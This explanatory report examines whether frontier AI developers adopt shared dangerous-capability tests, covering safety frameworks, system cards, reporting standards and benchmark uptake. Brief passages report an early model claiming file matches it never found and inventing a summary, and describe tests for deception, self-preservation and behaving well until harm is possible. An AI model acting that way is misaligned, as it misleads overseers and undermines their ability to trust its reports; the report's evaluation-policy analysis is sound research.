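# Whether standardised AI tests will be adopted widely enough to constrain risky development

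## What is a standardised AI test, and how could it restrain a developer?

A standardised AI test has a fixed method, scoring rule and reporting format, so that anyone can compare the results for different AI systems. Most such tests are used to track technical progress. Since 2022, some researchers, companies and governments have also wanted to test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at helping with biological weapons, and hold the model back if its results cross a threshold set beforehand. The plan applies to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. It is meant to lower catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or comparable damage, for example through AI-aided weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. How much it could achieve depends on how many of those developers adopt the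 tests and what adoption obliges them to do.

Five organisations come up often in this field. METR, a research non-profit, measures what frontier models can do on their own. It accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government's testing team, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its methods. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. (Recent NIST notices begin the centre's name with "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards", apparently because of an executive order to rename AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a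 lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on another agency.) The Frontier Model Forum is the large developers' own body for working out safety practice. MLCommons, an industry consortium known mainly for benchmarks of computing speed, has also built a safety benchmark, and the AI Alliance's *Glossary of Terms* adapts some definitions from that project.

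### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is any structured attempt to find out what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, biologists might spend a week trying to get laboratory advice out of a chatbot and record its answers. A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation, a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy as a common benchmark. Its questions cover knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that might interest a malicious actor.

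A standardised test needs more than a benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* warns that small changes in how testers word a prompt can substantially change a benchmark score. Two companies can therefore put the same questions to their models and publish scores that aren't comparable.

A testing standard is an agreed document on how to run, report or audit tests, and it need not specify the tasks. For example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces CAISI's January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which covers everything from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. Two developers could follow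 that method exactly and still produce results that can't be compared, so wide adoption of a testing standard is weak evidence that a common test exists.

The remaining terms come from developers' own documents. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. It might state that the model answered 60 per cent of a set of virology questions and that outside experts found two ways past its refusals. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if they appear. The framework includes capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and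 deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

That threshold is defined in words, so somebody has to decide which test scores would cross it. The UK AI Security Institute's longer-term ambition was to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and to specify in advance which results would count as crossing it.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures what a system can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. Testers want refusals switched off, since otherwise they cannot tell whether a model is declining to answer or is unable to. According to CAISI, developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. A behaviour test measures what the system tends to do, such as whether it deceives the person supervising it. A safeguard test measures how well the refusals, filters and monitoring hold up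 against someone trying to get around them. A model can have dangerous capabilities and still have strong safeguards, so a system card that does not separate the two results is hard to interpret.

The most important of these has changed as models have improved. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk on the project that became METR, Barnes (2023) described asking OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to improve the program it ran in. The model searched a file, got a blank result, reported finding matches and made up a summary of them. Nobody needed a behaviour test to judge such a model safe, because it was not capable enough to be dangerous. Once a model is capable enough, the case for its safety has to rest on how it behaves and on the safeguards around it. Testers then face what Barnes called the more difficult questions, such as whether a model is behaving well only until it has an opportunity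 to do harm.

Automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, are a natural basis for a standardised test. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends them for their scale and their consistency across models. But the UK AI Security Institute would not make strong claims from them alone. It wants them used alongside expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model freely, and human uplift studies, which compare people working with the AI system to people working with existing tools such as web search. Those methods are closer to real use, but they are slow and rely on human judgement. Barnes was not troubled by the expense, since a company spending hundreds of millions on a training run can afford a few per cent for checking it. Barnes worried more about subjectivity, since a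 standard should not depend on whether the auditor likes the company.

### Running a test, reporting it, being bound by it

"Adoption" can mean that a developer runs a test, reports the result in a comparable form, or must act on the result. A hypothetical test shows how much these meanings differ.

Suppose biosecurity experts recruit 200 volunteers with no laboratory training to work through harmless procedures that stand in for the hard steps in making a biological weapon. Half the volunteers have the AI system, with its refusals turned off, and half have only a search engine. Graders mark the work against a fixed list without knowing which group each volunteer was in. The score is the gap between the two groups' success rates, and the experts set the danger line at 20 percentage points.

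A company might run the test on its new model and find that 12 per cent of the search-engine group succeed, compared with 37 per cent of the AI group. It could then keep the result private. It could also repeat the test without the hardest procedures, or on an early version of the model, and write in its system card that it carried out extensive biological testing. A survey that recorded only which companies use the test would still count this company as an adopter.

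Comparable reporting requires the company to publish the 25 points along with the details needed to interpret them: which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were off, how many volunteers took part and the margin of error. If a rival has published 8 points on the same terms, buyers, journalists and officials can see which model gives a novice more help, though nothing yet stops the company from releasing its model.

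The result constrains a developer only if the consequences of a score above 20 are set in advance and someone outside the product team can check. For example, the developer might have to withhold the model and build nothing larger until its safeguards pass their own test. A law, a contract or a published policy could set this rule, though a company can rewrite its own policy. The rule must also cover uncertain results. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that 25-point gap is about 11 points either way, so the true figure could be below 20, and a company keen to launch could use that uncertainty to argue for release.

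A developer can reach the last of these stages without passing through the middle one. Developers promise in their safety frameworks to act on results, but the Frontier Model Forum says they choose whichever assessment method suits each model, so a promise may depend on a test that no other company runs. Many companies do publish scores on ordinary benchmarks, but nobody is obliged to act on them.

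### From a test result to a safer world

A test can prevent a catastrophe only if four things happen for the same dangerous model: the scheme covers its developer, the test detects the danger, the developer or a regulator responds, and the response works. The probability that all four happen can be no higher than the probability of the least likely one.

Barnes asked why anyone would build a catastrophic system. They probably either believed wrongly that it was safe, or knew the risk and felt that a competitor would go ahead anyway. An accurate test can correct the mistaken belief, but the pressure from competitors eases only if they have accepted the same limit. The argument therefore depends on wide adoption as well as good measurement.

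Even excellent tests with sincere participants can leave some developers or models uncovered. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) acknowledges that its own proposal could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could. Outsiders can test some models without the developer's help, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, but METR does this after release. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run or alter, cannot be recalled by then. A company may also use a powerful model internally for months before any release test.

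Tests can miss a danger even when every developer is covered by them and willing to act on the results. The UK AI Security Institute did not claim that its tests reveal everything a determined user could get from a model. It found that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one is weak evidence about the others, and it considered the science too young to certify any system as safe. METR also worried about false alarms. A test that constantly raises them would be a poor basis for halting anything, and developers would presumably learn to discount it.

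A developer may carry on even if it knows the alarm is real. The METR proposal accepted that a developer might in some scenarios continue if it thought its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other ways of preventing that progress, and said openly that its own work was no longer safe. Governments may lack the power to make it stop. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major American developers now gave CAISI early access to their models, but the arrangement was voluntary and the centre had no permanent legal standing.

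Even a prompt response may not remove the danger. In METR's example of a model that could help with bioweapons, the developer has to stop users from getting that help and also stop thieves from stealing the model. A company that cancels the launch but secures its servers poorly has done only the first. A pause at one company also helps only until another trains an equally capable model. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how frontier developers could address this by pausing together when one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous model.

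### Where the proposal came from

The September 2022 job advertisement *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev* describes how test results could limit AI development. In it, Barnes wrote that her team at the Alignment Research Center wanted to create metrics that AI companies could commit to. For example, a company whose model reached capability threshold X would not train a larger one until it had met threshold Y for alignment, which is roughly how far a system does what people intend. The team, ARC Evals, had evaluated GPT-4 and Claude by March 2023 and later became METR.

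Barnes's talk that year added a political strategy, which was to write a good standard before lawmakers became heavily involved, get some friendly companies to sign it, and then ask governments to make it mandatory. She thought companies might agree more readily than their conduct suggested, because the conditions would restrict them only once signs of danger appeared, which many of them did not expect soon.

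Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, by the dates in LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), and ARC Evals published the general proposal a week later. A good policy, in its account, would state:

- the test findings that make further scaling unsafe
- the protections that current models need
- the procedure for catching early warnings
- the response, including a readiness to pause
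- the means by which outsiders could verify all this

ARC Evals expected the scheme to appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought that fear was premature, since development would stop only if dangerous capabilities appeared. It also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and in October it edited the post after readers worried that it might be mistaken for a substitute for regulation. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year.

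Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. They also promised to say which risks they considered intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. At the close of the summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

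The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) states that the companies' pledge was voluntary. The pledge left each company to define its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and did not specify any test that all 16 would run. By April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had listed frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and companies have kept revising them since.

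## Which safety tests do developers use now?

Frontier developers do test their models for danger, but they seldom publish scores on the same safety tests as their rivals. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, measured the gap. The researchers took one prominent model from each of seven developers and recorded which of nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks the developer had reported for it. ("Responsible AI" is a wide label that covers fairness, privacy and factual accuracy as well as misuse.)

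| Model | Developer | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |

Together, the developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 possible responsible-AI results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has more than two responsible-AI results, and only GPT-5.2 has a score on StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model's refusals hold up against attempts to get around them. A general reluctance to publish explains some of the missing results, since xAI reported none of the 18 benchmarks for Grok 4.1, and Meta and Mistral reported few of either kind. It can't explain Google's missing results,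 because Google published eight capability scores for Gemini 3 and no responsible-AI scores.

Few of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks bear on catastrophic risk. BBQ tests for social bias and SimpleQA for factual errors. HarmBench and StrongREJECT concern harmful requests, while MakeMePay and MakeMeSay concern manipulation. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy come closest to measuring a dangerous capability. A developer could report results for most of these benchmarks and reveal little about whether its model could help with a biological attack. The list also omits the Virology Capabilities Test, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported some version of it in 2025. The table is therefore better evidence about responsible-AI reporting in general than about shared tests for dangerous capabilities.

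An empty cell means only that the developer published no score. Stanford HAI notes that the companies run internal evaluations and red teaming but rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public database of test results, treats every missing entry as "a claim not made" and never fills one in with an estimate. Google's row shows why this caution is sensible. It has no Gemini 3 score for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, although the company's report on the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro included that test. Google may have stopped running the test, stopped publishing the result, or published it somewhere the Index did not count.

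Some of the gaps in developers' reporting are justified, because a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic, and a universal score is therefore hard to devise. Tests of refusals apply more uniformly, but developers also differ widely in whether and how they report those. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources, found that developers' reporting on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact was similarly sparse, and declining in some areas.

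### Who runs the tests

System cards contain many tests that are not on Stanford's list. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 others, or a little over two per card.

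Different developers use the same outside evaluators. The evaluators' money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. Some evaluators receive funds from developers whose models they help evaluate. The paper can count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so its total of 519 omits any test that a company ran but left out of the system card. The total also doesn't measure effort, since a one-day quiz and a three-month trial each count as one test.

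The late-2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a comparison of eight developers by an advocacy group, names some of these evaluators. OpenAI listed nine outside testers for GPT-5 and Anthropic listed two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both lists included the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Google DeepMind and xAI reported using outside testers without naming them. Z.ai named an academy under the Chinese industry ministry. The entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba read "Not Mentioned", so it is unclear whether outsiders tested their models.

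The same evaluator can run different tests on different companies' models. The UK institute examined OpenAI's model for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and tried to break its safeguards, while it examined Anthropic's for signs of misalignment, such as acting to preserve itself. Outside testers' access also varied. OpenAI's testers had at most three weeks of continuous access before release, Google DeepMind's had between three and five weeks, and xAI's had more than five. OpenAI and xAI let testers use a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, whereas Google DeepMind only switched off the filters around its normal model. A low score for Google DeepMind's model might therefore reflect refusals that the other two companies had removed.

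Developers also have some control over what the public learns from outside testing. OpenAI's testers needed its approval to publish anything from the period before release. Google DeepMind paid its testers for their time, collected their raw data and had its own staff write the reports. Payment is fairly common elsewhere too. The research group Epoch AI lists on its *support us* page paid work for OpenAI on FrontierMath, Epoch's own mathematics benchmark, and paid model evaluations for Google DeepMind.

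Outside testers have come closest to giving a common exam, by using the same material at several companies. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* reports that in late 2024 the British and American institutes tested both Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with Cybench and LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, had helped to pay for both benchmarks. METR covered more companies in May 2026. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026) reproduces METR's announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it test their best internal models and read the reasoning those models write out before answering. METR also reviewed unpublished evidence on whether the companies could lose control of their own AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. xAI took part in neither the 2024 tests nor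 METR's.

### What a comparable report would contain

Readers can compare two scores only if they know how each company got its result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out the information a system card should give. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and the companies, and limited the first version to benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

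- Relevance to a threat (3 criteria): the danger the test bears on, the results that would rule the worrying capability in or out, and a sample question with a response.
- Construction and grading (9): the number of questions, their type and the scoring method, and how the testers wrote and checked the grading criteria. If people graded the answers, the report says who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, the report identifies the model, describes the process and says whether anyone compared its marks with those of other graders.
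- Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance (3): the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques the testers used.
- Performance (3): typical or best scores, the margin of error and number of runs, and results under altered conditions.
- Comparison (5): if people took the test too, how the testers recruited them, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's and how the testers got their best effort. Otherwise, the reason for having no human comparison, and some substitute for it.
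- Interpretation (5): the company's conclusion and its link to the evidence, the findings that would have overturned that conclusion, a forecast of performance in the near future, the time staff had to interpret results before release, and any notable disagreement among them.

No single test has to meet all 28 of STREAM's criteria, because some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones. A company that considers a detail too dangerous to publish can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. STREAM covers only how companies report tests, so a company could satisfy every criterion with a bad test. Like the NIST drafts, it lets companies choose different tests.

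### What three system cards left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard, which all three researchers had helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To limit the effect of personal judgement, two of them usually marked each test separately before the group settled disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for objections. They chose some of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and some other developers had published too little for a useful comparison, so the results probably overstate how well the industry reported its tests at that time.

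Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No single report did nearly as well. Counting partial credit, OpenAI's met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another, Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19. None of the companies printed a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

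The Virology Capabilities Test shows how such gaps affect comparisons between models. The test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory problems. All three companies reported a version of it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used an early set of questions and had the model pick one right answer, while Anthropic used the harder form, in which the model must find every right answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59 per cent on the easier form. When SecureBio later gave both models the harder form, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the o3 report, but someone who read only the system card could have missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

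Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology scores but no human scores for comparison, while the other two developers gave human scores but no margins of error. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made the results look like steady progress. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder form of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model. Anthropic reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but published none of them, so readers can't tell whether they test memory for facts or the ability to plan.

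The companies certainly ran these tests but failed to report them fully, in some cases for defensible reasons. A sample question might help an attacker or leak into a later model's training data, and details of elicitation can be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues also thought that reports had become more detailed over time, so the counts from 2025 should not be used to describe reports from late 2026.

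### The wider public record

More developers report ordinary benchmarks than safety tests, but the results often come without the settings needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the EvalEval database, covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting, such as the limit on answer length or the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. Tests of AI agents need further details, including the limits on each attempt, and these were always missing from the record.

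The database held 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had published a result. For these, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent. The documentation for the median benchmark contained 10.7 per cent of the information the researchers looked for. The team collected much of this material automatically from leaderboards and testing software, so the database may be missing settings that companies mention in the prose of long system cards. The 96.5 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often the information is unpublished.

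Readers can rarely check one source against another, because 98.2 per cent of the pairings have only one source. Where more than one organisation reported the same measure, their scores differed by over 5 per cent in 94 of 181 cases. Developers were the only source for 0.8 per cent of pairings on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1 per cent on tests of agents. This suggests that most public scores on safety benchmarks come from tests run by someone other than the developer, which fits Stanford's nearly empty table.

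Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the overall transparency of 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI concluded that the companies had become less transparent. The fall is hard to interpret because the index team had also changed the indicators, made several of them stricter, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and six whose reports the team had to compile, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies were least transparent about training data, computing resources and effects after release, so the index is only indirect evidence about safety tests.

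### The releases of autumn 2026

Most of these figures describe models that the companies have since replaced. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Cybersecurity is where the new releases come closest to a shared test of a dangerous capability. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reported Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on three benchmarks, by 88.2 per cent to 85.4 on SEC-bench Pro, 54.8 to 42.4 on ExploitGym and 71 to 68 on CWE-bench. Google offers the model to cyber defenders, so a high score is good for business and gives the company a reason to draw out the model's full ability. It might not have that reason if a high score meant delaying the release.

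Its rivals' announcements used other measures. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2 per cent more vulnerabilities than its own Opus 5.5 on an internal test in which models try to rediscover known software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. Nobody could rank the three companies' models from these claims.

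Developers' results might not be comparable even on a shared benchmark. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so Anthropic's result on any hacking test could depend on which of the two it used. The launch announcements do not establish that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI report any test of dangerous capability under the same conditions. The full system cards contain much more detail and may include tests that match more closely.

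The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs one set of general capability tests on models from many developers, and both Google and Anthropic cite its Intelligence Index. It also compares models on factual recall and made-up answers. Gemini 4 Carbon came top on that test with 54 on a scale from -100 to 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Outsiders can also compare how readily models give harmful answers, as MLCommons does with its AILuminate benchmark. These tests don't require the developers' agreement, since anyone can pay to use the models. But testing whether a closed model can help with biological weapons does, because only the developer can switch off the refusals.

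### How deep adoption goes

The best-supported finding is that developers run safety tests. The 519 evaluations in system cards are a minimum, because they exclude any the companies did not publish. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published results, so they may have tested extensively in private or not at all.

Developers often report comparable results for general capability but rarely for dangerous capabilities. Three large developers came close with the virology test, each publishing a version in the same spring, but their questions, answer formats and supporting figures differed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes outside assessment as voluntary and limited to a few developers and a small number of specialised evaluators.

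Anthropic published a threshold for each of its benchmarks in the Claude 4 report, and OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, but neither company's report explained what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. OpenAI's safety framework promises independent evaluation only if the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 25 per cent for replication by third parties because it contains no general promise to have anyone repeat the company's tests. The companies have thus adopted safety testing widely, but at the shallowest depth. When they have promised to act on a result, outsiders usually cannot compare that result with a rival's.

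## Why do some benchmarks spread through AI research while others are ignored?

Researchers take up a benchmark when it is cheap to run, gives a clear score and helps them publish. According to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), government funders brought benchmarking into machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in the field, because they wanted to know what their grants had achieved. Researchers then continued the practice themselves, and a few benchmarks have spread across the field without any law or contract requiring them.

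### What makes a benchmark catch on

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, had most of the qualities a benchmark needs to spread. A program guesses what each picture shows, and in the best-known version it fails if none of its first five guesses is right. From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly competition, so everyone could see who was ahead. There was also plenty of room for improvement. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of about 15 per cent, against about 26 per cent for the runner-up, and most of the field soon switched to its method.

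ImageNet was also cheap to use. Koch and colleagues point out that a well-funded institution can pay once to collect and label the data, and other researchers can then test their programs with little effort. ImageNet's creators meant it for recognising and locating objects, but it became so popular that researchers now regularly use it to judge programs that generate images.

*SWE-bench* (2023), a programming test, has similar advantages. Its 2,294 problems come from the records of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. Software then runs tests on the repaired code, so nobody has to judge the answer. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the problems, so later models had plenty of room to improve. SWE-bench also has a public leaderboard, with a simple "Bash Only" setting for comparing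 the language models themselves rather than the software that companies build around them.

A benchmark can stay popular because it is already well known. Reviewers expect to see it, and Koch and colleagues describe researchers reusing recognisable benchmarks to make their work look legitimate, even where a more specific test might suit the problem better.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) checked some of these explanations by comparing 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones. All 40 came from language or image research and had their first results in 2018.

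| Trait | Heavily used | Little used |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reporting results (median) | 14 | 2 |
| Types of task (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Component benchmarks (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Has its own leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% |
| Began as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |

A leaderboard seems to help a benchmark spread, but 13 of the 20 popular datasets had none. People who set up a leaderboard probably also put more work into the rest of the benchmark, so the leaderboard itself may be only part of the reason these benchmarks spread. Competitions made no detectable difference, which suggests that ImageNet's yearly contest is a poor guide to what works in general. With only 40 datasets, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

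### Most benchmarks get little use

Koch's team and Ott's team both used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of AI results. Koch's team downloaded it in June 2021 and sorted the papers into 133 communities, each working on one broad task. For each community they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is the average difference in use between pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use, with a correction for small samples. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

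By 2020 the median community had a coefficient of 0.60. A community with five datasets would have that coefficient if its papers used one dataset 17 times and the other four twice each. After adjusting for the size and age of the communities, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. Datasets from 12 institutions accounted for over half of all recorded uses.

A shortage of alternatives does not explain this concentration. In the median community, 62.5 per cent of the datasets were built for the community's own task, but datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for 57.8 per cent of use. In language research, the median share of borrowed datasets was only 27.4 per cent, and concentration grew more slowly. Koch and colleagues could not say why, though they suggest that text may be easier to collect and label than images.

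Ott and colleagues counted 3,765 language and vision benchmarks with at least one published result. Only 1,935 of them, or 51 per cent, had results from three or more dates. Some of the others look abandoned but probably had users whose results were missed, since the researchers estimated that the catalogue they used held only about a third of record-setting results.

Researchers in at least one branch of AI still rely heavily on a few popular datasets. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of research on software that suggests films or products, found that the average paper used about 2.9 datasets, and that a few datasets dominated while many others were rarely used.

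Frontier developers also have far more benchmarks available than they use in common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected for audit any benchmark that appeared in the main results tables of at least two of five recent models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese companies. The reasoning was that a test several developers chose independently must be important evidence of capability. But the choices aren't fully independent, because each company has a reason to publish the numbers its rivals publish.

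### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, and so near the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer rank them. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record benchmark scores by how the record changed over time. In 460 of them the record rose fairly steadily, in 241 it stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, and in 378, about a third, it came close to its ceiling early and then barely moved.

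Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error expected in that gap to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the error. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

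The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the error is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, not the number itself, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the top model scores 80 per cent on a 500-question test and the fifth scores 75. Their method gives an index of about 0.85, which counts as high saturation, while using all 500 questions gives about 0.03, which counts as low. When they tested this choice, most benchmarks moved to a different category, but their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

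Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues gave BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as an example. Yet *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which tracked eight frontier developers on 24 benchmarks, treats BIG-Bench Hard as saturated for those companies. The same study found that the median time between advances was mostly between 2.6 and 4.8 months, so a survey of leaderboards can go out of date before it is published.

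When the leading companies drop a saturated benchmark, smaller developers lose a way to compare themselves with the leaders. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, or on MATH-500, the two tests where Indian models had their strongest results. A company may also leave out a benchmark to save money or avoid an unflattering result, so a missing score does not prove saturation.

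### The life of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to fix flaws in the original SWE-bench, which had vague problem descriptions and tests that rejected correct fixes. It worked with 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the original problems, with three developers independently reviewing each one, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented the result as part of the company's work on its safety framework, in which the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. A company could therefore use the same benchmark to advertise a model and to help judge its danger.

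Developers quickly adopted SWE-bench Verified. The timeline of 2025 releases in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 (63.8 per cent), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (76.3). By March 2026, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) had compiled scores for 34 models from 10 developers, mostly from the companies' own announcements. The panel shows that reporting was widespread, but it leaves out models without a score, so it can't show the share of models for which developers reported one.

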